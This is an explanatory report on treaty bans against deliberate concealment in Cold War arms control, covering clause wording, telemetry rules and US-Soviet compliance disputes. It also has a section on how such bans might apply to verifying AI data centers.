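# Bans on deliberate concealment in arms control and their application to AI facilities

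## What is a ban on deliberate concealment, and why did arms control need one?

A ban on deliberate concealment is a treaty promise not to hide restricted weapons from the satellites and other remote sensors a rival uses to check compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union made that promise on 26 May 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements that make up SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Neither agreement allowed on-site inspections. Instead, each government agreed to let the other monitor it from outside and not to interfere.

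This avoided a dispute over inspectors that dated back to 1946. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), a conference paper by a RAND Corporation analyst, says the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection until 1970. The Soviet Union usually replied that inspection before general disarmament was an excuse for espionage. The objection had some merit. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country's aircraft could survey the other's territory freely. *The politics of verification*, a chapter of Allan Krass's 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that American planners of the time had the weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces and chiefly lacked good data on the targets, which free overflight would have supplied.

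Neither side, however, was as consistent as its speeches suggested. In the talks on banning nuclear tests, the Soviet Union at one point accepted three on-site inspections a year, while the United States reduced its demand from twenty to seven. The United States was also less keen on inspection when the inspectors would be Soviet. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, acknowledged that the aircraft maker Lockheed might not like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops. The Soviet Union's flat refusal of on-site inspection in 1970 probably spared Washington some awkward questions too.

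### From the test-ban talks to SALT I

The treaties call a state's own remote sensors its "national technical means of verification". The idea behind the phrase took shape in Geneva in 1958. Experts from East and West met there from 1 July to 21 August to work out how to detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes the conference as in effect a meeting of the Soviet Union with the West. Later that year, at another Geneva conference, on forces in Europe, the Soviet delegation proposed aerial reconnaissance and observation posts along the East-West border, and the discussions that followed covered photography and radar from satellites for the first time. By Perry's account, the words "existing means of detection" entered the test-ban talks in 1961 and had become "national technical means" in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, with the Soviets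 contributing the word "technical".

The last step in that account is doubtful. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, another chapter of Krass's book, dates the first use of the phrase in a treaty to the ABM Treaty of 1972. Krass was listing the agreements that contain the phrase, so his date is safer to rely on.

The Soviet Union dropped its objection to satellite photography in 1963. In 1960 Soviet spokesmen were still calling intelligence satellites unlawful, and in the same year Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. But in July 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev suggested to the Belgian foreign minister that satellites could replace inspectors in checking a test ban. The Soviet Union never officially explained the change. Krass's best guess is that Soviet leaders had seen how useful their own satellites would be.

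The United States had meanwhile become confident in its satellites. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history drawn from declassified files, starts with the first successful photographic mission of the CORONA satellite programme in August 1960. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, publicly suggested that the United States rely on its own "unilateral capability" so that inspection would not become an obstacle. In a 1968 report, American intelligence analysts said that the Soviet Union had begun no new complexes of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the past year, because they believed that CORONA would have photographed them. Officers of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the satellites, were less sure, and complained repeatedly during the talks that negotiators expected too much of the satellites.

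"National technical means" was also a euphemism, because neither government discussed its spy satellites in public. The United States did not admit until 1978 that it photographed Soviet territory from space. To get around the secrecy, NASA had proposed in 1969 a satellite that both sides could acknowledge, built only for treaty verification, but the administration did not take up the offer. The treaties left the phrase undefined because American officials did not want to disclose their more sensitive sensors and feared that a partial list would leave anything not on it unprotected.

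### Three promises, and a silo

The verification clause is almost identical in the two agreements. It is Article V of the Interim Agreement, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints. Each state promised to use its national technical means in keeping with generally recognised principles of international law, not to interfere with the other side's, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification, though it did not have to change its current construction practices. Negotiators had informally agreed to the bans on interference and concealment by December 1970, when an American report from the Helsinki talks described an implied "understanding" on each.

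Because the parties promise to use only lawful means of monitoring, the agreement does not protect espionage. A state may still hide its secrets from spies and shoot down an aircraft that enters its airspace. The other two promises, which ban interference and concealment, protect lawful sensors. The ban on interference achieves little without the ban on concealment, as the example of a missile silo shows.

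A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground that holds a missile ready for launch. The Interim Agreement barred the construction of additional ICBM silos, so a satellite photograph of a fresh excavation in a missile field would be strong evidence of a breach. But if the builder first puts up a large shed and digs underneath it, the satellite can photograph only the roof, even though nobody has interfered with it. If the two states have promised only to leave each other's satellites alone, the builder has broken no promise about verification, and the rival cannot prove that there is a silo under the shed. If they have also promised not to use deliberate concealment, the rival can object to the shed itself without knowing what is in it. The builder then has to show that it has always built this way or that the shed has nothing to do with missiles.

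*SALT II* (1979), a Mershon Center paper that Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman wrote for a mock Senate hearing at Ohio State University, argued that cameras can reveal an attempt at deception even when they cannot see through it. A rival would then at least know where to direct its question.

Perry treats the shed and the jammer as two forms of interference, passive and active. States were more likely to be tempted by the passive form. Krass compared attacking a satellite to firing on a ship in international waters, and thought it very improbable in peacetime whatever the treaties provided. Putting up a roof carries no such risk. But Krass also considered camouflage against satellite photography elaborate and often unreliable, so something as large as a silo was already hard to hide, and the ban on concealment mattered more for things that were easy to hide.

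The ban also restricted Moscow more than Washington. The journalist John Newhouse, whom Perry quotes, observed that the Soviet Union had the advantage of a closed society competing with an open one, and that the United States concealed little of what it did. American budgets, congressional hearings and trade journals gave Soviet analysts much of the kind of information that American analysts had to get from satellites.

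### Monitoring, verification and "adequate" verification

Monitoring is the collection of evidence, and verification is the broader task of judging from that evidence whether a state has kept its promises. SIPRI's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Krass's book, divides the work into stages: sensors gather data, technicians turn the data into usable form, analysts interpret it, and someone decides whether the event was a violation. In the case of the silo, taking the photograph is monitoring. Verification involves concluding that the hole is a silo, that it is new, and that the agreement forbids it. A better camera helps with the first conclusion but hardly at all with the last, which also depends on other evidence and on relations between the two governments.

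No set of sensors will catch everything, and American officials came to speak of "adequate" verification, which means detecting a violation before it matters militarily. Milburn and Watman write that the chance of timely discovery has to be "high enough to deter a significant violation". On this view, an unnoticed trivial breach matters little, because verification is meant to protect what a state gains from the treaty, not to win legal points.

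Their paper included a small calculation. A new strategic weapon goes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States had a fair to excellent chance of noticing covert work at every stage except research. Take a pessimistic figure of one half for each of the four later stages. The chance that a secret programme gets through all of them is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

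or about 6 per cent. Since a major programme took some ten years at the least, discovery at almost any point would leave time to respond.

Multiplying the four chances is valid only if they are independent, and they may not be, since a state that can hide its tests may well be good at hiding its factories. If success at one stage guaranteed success at the others, the chance of escape would be 50 per cent. The true figure lies between that and the multiplied one. It moves towards the lower end because different sensors watch different stages, with radars following test flights and satellites photographing factories and construction sites. Milburn and Watman also thought one half was far too low an estimate of America's chance of detection at each stage, but they were arguing that the second SALT treaty could be verified.

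Perry was less comfortable about timing. A new weapon takes so long to introduce, and costs so much, that a state caught with it half deployed might be about as well off as one that was never caught, so even delaying detection is worthwhile. He worried more about ambiguity. Gradual, small, inconspicuous signs are hard to interpret, and he doubted that a democracy would start an expensive arms build-up, even with timely warning, if its own experts disputed the evidence.

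What counts as significant depends on the weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has very weak provisions for checking compliance, yet in 1976 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency judged it to be in the American interest, reasoning that possession of biological weapons would not much alter the military balance between nuclear powers. The tolerance for violations was far smaller for long-range missiles. Krass settled on the same general test, the ability to detect militarily significant violations, and warned that weapons were becoming more mobile and easier to conceal.

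### Concealment, dispersal and hardening

A state that fears attack can protect an asset by concealing, dispersing or hardening it, and a ban on concealment directly restricts only the first. Concealment keeps a rival from knowing that the asset exists, where it is, or what it is. Dispersal spreads assets over many places, or keeps them moving, so that no single attack can destroy them all. Hardening means building or burying an asset so that it survives a direct attack.

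Of hardening, dispersal and concealment, only concealment protects weapons by preventing a rival from counting them. The Soviet ICBM silos of 1972 were hardened, and the United States could still count them. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department account of the talks, says that Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the negotiations. The same passage mentions the worry that heavy Soviet missiles might threaten American ones even in hardened launch sites. Submarines are the standard case of dispersal. A missile submarine on patrol is very hard to find, but it first has to leave a construction yard, where Milburn and Watman expected satellites to count it. A rival can therefore know how many submarines exist without knowing where they are.

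Dispersal on land is harder to monitor, because a vehicle small enough to keep moving can also fit in a garage. When the NRO estimated the cost of monitoring a treaty on missile defences, it planned on four flights a year of HEXAGON, its new wide-area camera satellite. In the worst case, it would have to search built-up areas for mobile launchers twice every six months, which would require six flights a year and cost an extra $96 million. Moving launchers around is not necessarily deliberate concealment, but it makes them more expensive to count even when a state is complying, and it gives a state that wants to cheat a way to start.

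### What there would be to count in AI

The corresponding object in artificial intelligence is the large data center. A frontier data center, one that can train or run the most capable AI models, holds many thousands of specialised chips, linked by a fast internal network so that they can work on one model at once. It needs an industrial-scale power supply, often with its own substation, and a cooling plant, since nearly all the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat. Some of this equipment stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it. Rivals might want to count such sites for much the same reason that they counted launchers. The number of chips a state can bring together limits how large a model it can train, and a promise to stay below some limit is worth little if nobody can check it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*,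 argues that states must be able to catch defectors quickly and reliably, or harmful defection becomes much more likely. He concedes that the locations of data centers could be sensitive, but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Unlike a missile silo, though, a data center has more than one use. The same chips can train a model that an agreement forbids or do ordinary commercial work, and counting buildings does not show which they are doing.

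## What did the treaties forbid, and what did they leave alone?

The reach of the 1972 ban on concealment depended on its wording, which negotiators changed several times over the next four decades. The SALT treaties banned only deliberate concealment. From 1987, negotiators dropped the word "deliberate" but let each side cover its missiles in the areas where it had declared them.

### The 1972 clause, word by word

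In Article V of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) and Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each side promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" of its compliance. Nearly every term in that phrase limits what the ban covers.

The word "deliberate" makes intent part of the offence, but the negotiators of 1972 did not define it. Every roof is built on purpose, so the word has to refer to an intent to hide something. A state that roofs a shipyard against snow may not have meant to hide anything. A rival's photographs show the roof but not the reason for it, so the builder can claim an innocent one.

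"Impede" is a lower bar than "prevent". In the ordinary sense of the word, a measure impedes counting if it makes counting slower or less certain. But the clause sets no threshold, and it is unclear whether a measure violates it by hiding an object from a camera when radar can still track that object. One side could argue that verification as a whole still works and so has not been impeded.

The reference to compliance ties the ban to the agreement's few limits. The Interim Agreement froze the construction of fixed land-based ICBM launchers and capped missile submarines and their launch tubes. It did not limit bombers, and on land it limited launchers rather than missiles. A state could therefore keep bombers under cover, or spare missiles in a warehouse, without breaking Article V. Mobile ICBM launchers were a less clear case. On 20 May 1972 the American delegation gave up its proposal to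 ban them and announced that the United States would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. This unilateral announcement did not create a provision, so it is hard to see how hiding a mobile launcher could have impeded verification of compliance with one.

The agreement froze each side's land-based missile launchers without stating the totals. In the letter submitting both agreements to President Nixon, the Department of State (1972) put the American total at 1,054 launchers and estimated the Soviet total at about 1,618, including those under construction. American officials were therefore checking the Soviet freeze against a figure they had largely worked out themselves. If the Soviet Union had successfully hidden silos before the signing, that starting figure would also have been wrong.

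The exemption for current practices covers construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul, so a yard that already built submarines in a covered hall could go on doing so. The exemption also helps an accuser, who cannot see intent in satellite photographs but can compare them with older ones to check whether a practice is new.

The United States was uneasy about how the exemption applied to submarines. In another statement of 20 May, its delegation stressed the importance of Article V and "in particular" its application to "fitting out or berthing submarines". Fitting out is the work done after the hull is launched, and berthing is mooring at a dock. Both give satellites a good opportunity to count launch tubes. Berthing is not on the list of exempt practices, while fitting out is arguably part of construction. The record lists the statement as unilateral and includes no Soviet reply, so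 it shows how Washington wanted the clause to be read but does not settle its meaning.

Questions of this kind went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that the ABM Treaty set up and that also served the Interim Agreement. According to the Department of State, one government could raise a doubt based on what its own sensors had gathered, and the other could provide information to clear it up. Providing information was voluntary, and the Commission had no power to rule on who was right.

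The same clause had a more varied job in the ABM Treaty, which restricted how states used some equipment as well as how much they had. Each side could keep up to 100 interceptor launchers in each of two areas. It also promised not to test air-defence missiles or radars in an anti-missile role, and, with some exceptions, not to build phased-array radars above a set "potential". (A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically, which suits it to tracking missiles.) Potential is the average emitted power multiplied by the area of the antenna, and the ceiling was three million watt-square metres:

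10,000 watts × 300 square metres = 3,000,000.

A photograph shows the antenna's area, but finding its power requires listening to the signal. A state could therefore frustrate verification by disguising a transmission or a test, even with every object in full view. The 1972 clause was broad enough to cover such disguises, but it did not mention tests or signals.

### What SALT II added

The SALT II treaty (1979) repeated the clause word for word as paragraph 3 of Article XV. The changes are in the agreed statements and common understandings that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed alongside the treaty.

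One of these finally defined deliberate concealment measures as those "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification" by national technical means. The definition is nearly circular, but it confirms that purpose matters, and the word "hinder" makes it harder to argue that only complete concealment would be a breach. Under Article XVII, the Consultative Commission was to consider "unintended impeding" of verification, so a state that interfered by mistake had not broken the treaty but could expect to be asked about it.

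Another understanding extended the ban to testing, and in particular to hiding which missile belonged to which launcher. Concealing a test could distort the count because SALT II counted weapons by type. The treaty capped each side at 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981, and set lower ceilings for missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), including a limit of 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs. If a state tested a missile even once with two or more such warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, and so did every launcher of the type that held or fired it. Suppose a state has 200 silos of one type and says their missiles carry a single warhead each. One flight test with two such warheads would put all 200 under the lower ceiling, so concealing the test could keep them out of the MIRV count even if the rival had photographed every silo.

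The strictest addition concerned shelters over ICBM silos. The parties agreed that, "in addition to" the general duty, neither would use such shelters if they impeded verification. This rule omits the word "deliberate", and the exemption for current practices does not obviously apply to it, since that exemption belongs to the general duty. A state that covered its silos only to protect them from the weather would therefore have been in breach if the covers impeded verification.

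SALT II's ban on concealment also left both sides free to test penetration aids, the decoys and similar devices that help a warhead get past missile defences. These devices hide warheads from the radar used to shoot them down. The negotiators evidently thought this close enough to forbidden concealment to need an explicit exception.

A ban on concealment was not enough for some weapons, because two aircraft can look the same and do different jobs. SALT II therefore required certain aircraft to have "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that show whether a plane can carry out a bomber's mission. The Soviet Union agreed to add such features to its 31 Myasishchev tankers, which were of the same basic type as one of its heavy bombers, within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The parties chose a cruder solution for the ICBM launchers at Derazhnya and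 Pervomaysk, resolving doubt about which were MIRVed by counting them all as MIRVed.

### Dropping the word "deliberate"

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its Article XII forbids concealment measures that impede verification and does not mention whether they are deliberate. It replaces the earlier exemption for construction practices with one for cover or concealment within a deployment area as part of normal training, maintenance and operations, including shelters against the weather. This exemption was meant to be temporary, since it applied only until each side had destroyed its missiles.

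The INF Treaty could use simpler wording partly because it stationed inspectors outside missile factories, which made a roof over a factory much less of a problem. According to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

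The START I treaty (1991), which cut long-range nuclear forces, again omitted the word "deliberate". Under Article IX, each side promised not to use concealment measures that impede verification. The ban expressly covers test ranges, where neither side may hide missiles, mobile launchers, or the link between a missile and its launcher. The article exempts "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas" and the use of environmental shelters.

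On paper, START I reversed the logic of the 1972 Interim Agreement, which had let a state continue its existing practices wherever it carried them out. Under START I, the legality of concealment depended on location. It was lawful at bases where each side had already told the other what it kept, and unlawful at test ranges, where the rival learned what a missile could do. It was also unlawful at any undeclared location if it kept the rival from checking the treaty's limits. The exemption for declared bases covered most of the land-based missiles that a state would want to protect in a war, so the ban was narrower than it first appears.

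The change reduced the accuser's need to prove a motive, but perhaps did not remove it. The word "concealment" itself suggests a purpose, so a lawyer for the accused could still argue that a roof built for another reason is not a concealment measure. The exemption for environmental shelters settles the most common version of that dispute in the accused's favor.

The rest of START I made the base exemption tolerable. The two sides exchanged a database of their forces and had to report changes to it. Each could carry out twelve kinds of on-site inspection and ask to see certain weapons in the open. Inspections of suspect sites were limited at first to six listed facilities, three in each country. Most of the data they exchanged could be published, but the Soviet Union wanted to keep geographic coordinates and site diagrams from the public, and the parties moved these into a separate agreement.

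New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, kept the formula almost unchanged in Article X. It forbade concealment measures that impede verification, including at test ranges, but still allowed environmental shelters and cover at ICBM bases.

### When could a state encrypt a missile test?

Telemetry is the radio data that a missile sends to the ground during a test flight so that its designers can see how it performed. A rival can intercept this data and use it to estimate the missile's throw-weight, roughly the weight of warheads and associated equipment that it can deliver. Acceleration readings are especially useful because, at a known thrust, a missile with a heavier load accelerates more slowly. If the telemetry is encrypted, the rival receives what looks like noise.

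SALT II let each side encrypt its telemetry unless doing so impeded verification of the treaty. The treaty limited throw-weight and the number of warheads on a missile, so data on either had to stay readable. It did not limit accuracy, so a state could encrypt guidance data if the data had no bearing on anything else in the treaty.

The rule is reasonable in principle but very difficult to apply, because a listener who cannot read a channel cannot tell whether it carried acceleration or the temperature of a guidance computer. The side that ran the test knows what the channel carried but has no duty to prove it. The listener's best argument is again a comparison over time, showing that analysts could read the channel on earlier flights but not on this one. Even then, the tester can reply that the channel now carries something else.

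Article X of START I removed the need to argue about which data were relevant by requiring a state to broadcast all the data it measured on board during each flight test of an ICBM or submarine-launched missile. The state could not encrypt or jam the signal, or send it in a narrow beam that only its own receivers could pick up. It also could not "encapsulate" the data, meaning record them on board for later recovery. After the flight, it had to hand over tapes of the broadcast and data to help the other side interpret them. The testing state still chose what to measure, so it could keep a quantity secret by not measuring it, but then its own engineers would not have the figure either.

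The treaty's counting rules explain why the negotiators wanted so much. START I limited the total throw-weight of each side's missiles and gave each missile type a fixed number of warheads. For some new types there was a minimum. It was the nearest whole number below 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead-carrying vehicle tested on it. Take an invented missile with a throw-weight of 1,200 kilograms and a lightest vehicle of 110 kilograms:

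(0.40 × 1,200) ÷ 110 = 4.36, which gives 4 warheads.

This missile would count as four warheads even if the owner had tested it with only one. If the owner could pass the throw-weight off as 900 kilograms, the result would be 3.27 and the missile would count as three. Across a hundred such missiles, the count would be a hundred warheads too low. The rules also counted a manoeuvre for releasing a warhead as a warhead, even when the missile released nothing, so a rival needed to see how the missile moved as well as what it released.

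Each side could still encrypt or encapsulate data on up to eleven flight tests a year. A test that used both methods counted twice, so at most five flights a year could use both. The exception covered only the front section of the missile, including the vehicles that carry the warheads. A state could have exploited this by routing data about the rocket stages through a warhead vehicle and encrypting them there, so Article X forbade states to broadcast such data from a warhead vehicle at all.

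Under New START, the two sides shared much less telemetry than under the 1991 rules. They exchanged it on an equal number of launches, up to five a year, and the state that conducted the launches chose which ones to share. The practical arrangements were still detailed, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* has separate parts on demonstrating playback equipment, supplying spare parts for it and training the other side to use it. The Heritage Foundation's critique, *New START: Potemkin Village Verification*, treated the 1991 rules as the minimum for the new treaty, including the ban on any practice that denies full access to telemetry.

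This criticism of verification is weaker than it sounds. New START did not limit throw-weight, and it counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles, which inspectors could check at the bases, so verification of its limits did not depend on listening to flight tests. In effect, the negotiators had brought back the relevance test and applied it in advance. The United States lost general insight into new Russian missiles, which is valuable to a defence ministry whether or not a treaty requires it.

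### Can many states make the same promise?

All of these treaties had two parties, or began with two. Andersson Sundén and colleagues searched the arms control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found seven bans on concealment and ten promises not to interfere with national technical means, all in bilateral treaties. They concluded that a multilateral AI treaty that did not obstruct such means would be novel.

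The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) contradicts this. Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in 1990 to limit tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment. Article XV forbids interference with another party's "national or multinational technical means" of verification (paragraph 2) and concealment measures that impede verification by those means (paragraph 3). The concealment ban has an exemption for normal training, maintenance and operations, similar to the one in the INF Treaty. Either the database leaves the CFE Treaty out or it codes the article differently. If the treaty is included, seven of the eight known bans would be bilateral.

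The Uppsala pattern still holds to some extent. The CFE Treaty set its main limits for two groups of states that matched the two alliances, so it was in many ways a bargain between two blocs, although twenty-two states signed it. The treaty shows that a ban on concealment can work as law among many states, but it is weaker evidence that states outside such a bargain would accept one.

The negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 suggest why states without satellites might not accept a ban on deliberate concealment. Some states objected to any use of national technical means because the few countries with the best sensors would use them selectively. Between the two superpowers, the ban was roughly an exchange, but a state without satellites gives up some of its own cover and gets much less back.

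At the insistence of the United States, the final text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows each party to use information from its own sensors, including as grounds for requesting an inspection. It also forbids interference with those sensors, which makes it a second multilateral exception to the Uppsala finding. But it contains no separate ban on concealment, and it even lets each state take the measures it considers necessary to protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the treaty. The negotiators could worry less about concealment because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. Unlike a missile silo, it shakes the ground and may release radioactive material, and the treaty provides for an international network of 337 facilities to detect these traces.

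### Which promises still bind anyone?

The table gives the position as of October 2026. "NTM" stands for national technical means.

| Treaty and clause | Act forbidden | Exemptions | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, Article V (1972) | Deliberate concealment that impedes verification by NTM | Current construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices | Expired in October 1977 |
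| ABM Treaty, Article XII (1972) | The same | The same | Ended by American withdrawal in June 2002 |
| SALT II, Article XV (1979) | The same, expressly including testing; also relevant telemetry denial and obstructive shelters over silos | Current practices, as above; tests of penetration aids; encryption that does not impede verification | Never entered into force |
| INF Treaty, Article XII (1987) | Any concealment that impedes verification by NTM | Normal training, maintenance and operations in deployment areas; weather shelters | Ended by American withdrawal in August 2019 |
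| START I, Articles IX and X (1991) | Any concealment that impedes verification by NTM, including at test ranges; denial of telemetry | Cover at ICBM bases and deployment areas; environmental shelters; data on up to eleven flight tests a year | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START, Article X (2010) | Any concealment that impedes verification by NTM, including at test ranges | Cover at ICBM bases; environmental shelters | Expired in February 2026 |
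| CFE Treaty, Article XV (1990) | Any concealment that impedes verification by national or multinational technical means | Normal training, maintenance and operations | Russia withdrew in November 2023; NATO members then suspended it |
| Comprehensive Test-Ban Treaty, Article IV (1996) | Interference with NTM; no separate ban on concealment | Protection of sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty | Not in force |

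Several of these dates make the treaties look more binding than they were. SALT II was never ratified, and would have expired at the end of 1985 even if it had been. The two governments observed it as a matter of policy until 1986. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, three years before the treaty expired. The United States, by contrast, followed the ABM Treaty's rules for withdrawal. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, President George W. Bush gave formal notice on 13 December 2001 and the United States left six months later.

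With New START gone, none of the concealment bans in the table binds the United States and Russia towards each other. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits the size of underground nuclear tests, also contains the related promise not to interfere with satellites and other sensors, and neither country appears to have withdrawn from it. But that promise protects sensors only while they are being used to check compliance with that treaty, and it does not mention concealment. The CFE ban may still bind the few parties that have neither left nor suspended the treaty, at most a handful of former Soviet republics. China was never a party to any of the concealment bans.

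## What happened when one side accused the other of hiding something?

In the 1970s, a state accused of hiding something usually denied it and then changed what it was doing. By the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union still denied the charges but changed little. In 1979, while the US Senate was considering SALT II, the State Department published a report on compliance in July, and the two men who had handled the complaints for the United States testified behind closed doors in September. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) contains both and is the fullest account of the earlier disputes. It is an American record, and most of it comes from an administration that wanted the Senate to approve SALT II.

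### The commission in Geneva

The Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that heard complaints, first met in Geneva in May 1973 and then at least twice a year. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy, an executive secretary and as many advisers as it liked. Sidney Graybeal, who had spent fourteen years at the CIA working on foreign missiles, was the American commissioner until 1976, and Robert Buchheim took over in 1977. Both men spent most of their time on routine matters, such as how to dismantle an old launcher, and only a small fraction on complaints.

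An American complaint began with the intelligence agencies. If analysts saw something that might violate an agreement, a working group from several departments reviewed the evidence and the president decided whether to raise it. There were no written criteria. Buchheim's rule was to leave out trivial matters, anything that might expose an intelligence source, and anything that would cost more to watch than it was worth. The commissioner then warned his Soviet counterpart and raised the question at a session, or in a smaller meeting if it was delicate. When the Soviets complained, the complaint was cabled to Washington the same day. Graybeal inferred from the replies to American complaints that they reached the Politburo. After the Soviets replied, American analysts went back to watching the site, and Washington decided whether to drop the matter.

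Resolving an accusation could take years. In 1973 the United States noticed new silos of an unfamiliar design in Soviet missile fields. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) put their number at about 150, or roughly 9 per cent of the American estimate of Soviet launchers, and reported that they had the blow-away doors and suspension gear of missile silos. The Soviet Union replied that they were hardened launch-control posts. Later intelligence supported that answer, and Washington closed the discussion in early 1977, although Heritage still worried that the posts could be loaded with missiles at short notice.

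The Commission met in private, and neither commissioner could publish its proceedings without the other's consent. Both American witnesses defended this rule because it let officials ask about an ambiguous site without newspapers concluding that the treaty was collapsing. Buchheim said that the Soviets would put up with the word "cheating" in the room but not "out in the street". Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that, as a result, the public heard specific charges in the press and only general reassurance from the government. Some of those charges were wrong. In 1975 there were reports that Soviet lasers had blinded American satellites, which would have broken the promise not to interfere with them. American analysts traced the events to large fires along broken gas pipelines.

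Every complaint also revealed something about what the accuser could see. Graybeal considered Soviet uncertainty about American sensors one of the best deterrents to cheating, so each complaint weakened that deterrent somewhat. He knew of no case in which the need for secrecy had kept the United States from complaining, but by December 1985 there were two. In *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a now-declassified White House directive, President Reagan noted that his government had raised every issue with Moscow except two sensitive ones.

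The Soviet side insisted on a rough balance of complaints. When the United States asked about Soviet launchers, the Soviet Union asked about 177 American silos built for the obsolete Atlas and Titan I missiles. The silos had all been empty since 1966. Some had new owners, and the committee's chairman, Frank Church, mentioned one in Idaho that held pesticides. Graybeal thought the Soviets knew the silos were no longer in use and asked about them to keep the complaints balanced.

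### A rise in Soviet concealment, and a net over a silo

The first American complaint about concealment was that the Soviet Union had substantially increased it around strategic weapons programmes during 1974. The State Department did not publish what the Soviet Union was covering or how. It conceded that the concealment had not yet prevented verification, but feared that it would become an obstacle if it kept growing. The United States raised the issue with the Soviet side, and in early 1975 American analysts concluded that the concealment no longer seemed to be expanding.

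The concealment had stopped growing, but the State Department did not claim that it had shrunk. It is also unclear whether the complaint caused the change. According to Graybeal, the United States first raised compliance questions in the Commission at a special session in early 1975, at about the time that analysts noticed the levelling-off. Unless the United States had already complained through another channel, the Soviet Union had very little time to react. Opponents of SALT II did not accept that anything had improved. Senator Gordon Humphrey (1980), in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, described a massive Soviet camouflage effort under way since 1972.

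The next complaint was about a single object. In early 1977 the United States saw a large net over a silo that the Soviet Union was converting at a missile test range. SALT I barred any significant increase in the dimensions of a silo, which the two sides took to mean more than 10 to 15 per cent. Even that allowance was generous, as the Heritage Foundation pointed out, because the volume of a cylinder depends on its width twice over. A silo 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper has

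1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52

times the volume, or room for a missile about half as large again. A net could hide the work while the silo was growing. The Soviet Union replied that the Interim Agreement did not apply to what it was doing there, and then took the net down.

This is the best evidence that a complaint could work. The United States pointed to one object and one limit, and it could check the result with its own cameras. The other side also gave up very little by conceding.

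### The shelters over American silos

Graybeal considered only one Soviet complaint legitimate, and it too was about covers. From 1962 to 1972 the United States used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to protect Minuteman missile silos from the weather during construction and modernisation. In 1973 it switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Four to twelve of these were up at any time, each for ten days to four weeks.

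The Soviet Union argued that the shelters over American silos were deliberate concealment and that the United States should stop using them. The United States replied that the shelters were only for protection from the weather. That was probably true, but it did not answer the Soviet point that a satellite could not see under them. The exemption for current practices did not help the United States much either, because the shelters it had used before 1972 were no more than about a quarter of the size.

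In early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half, after both sides had confirmed that neither should use covers that impeded verification. The smaller shelters were still about twice as large as the largest of the old ones, and the Soviet side said that they still impeded verification. The United States answered that it had always complied and needed to do nothing more. In November 1978 the Soviet negotiators in the SALT II talks made a stronger argument. The shelters made it harder to tell the silos of single-warhead Minuteman missiles from those of Minuteman missiles with several warheads, which the treaty would count differently. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, six years after it had introduced them, and the two sides wrote the ban on obstructive silo shelters into SALT II.

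Neither government admitted intending to hide anything, and in this case it was the United States that cited an innocent motive to justify the shelters. The dispute ended when the two governments stopped arguing about why the shelters were there and focused on what they prevented the other side from counting.

### Submarines

In May 1980 American newspapers reported that the Soviet Union had put a canvas tarpaulin over part of a very large, newly launched submarine. Humphrey, citing a newspaper column and a news report, wrote that the canvas might be hiding launchers for a new missile. He thought the covering arguably broke the SALT II rule against concealing the link between a missile and its launcher. The charge is consistent with the worry the American delegation raised in 1972 about submarines being fitted out, but the evidence is thin. Humphrey mentioned no Soviet reply, and the tarpaulin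 was not among the seven findings against the Soviet Union that the White House (1984) published.

A better-documented dispute about submarines concerned the number of missile launchers. The Soviet Union could have more than 740 submarine missile launchers only if it dismantled older ones to offset the excess, and it had four months to do so after a new submarine left for sea trials. In 1975 American intelligence expected Moscow to report that it was six launchers over 740. Moscow reported 23, and the CIA later confirmed that figure. By then the Soviet Union had begun to dismantle 34 old launchers.

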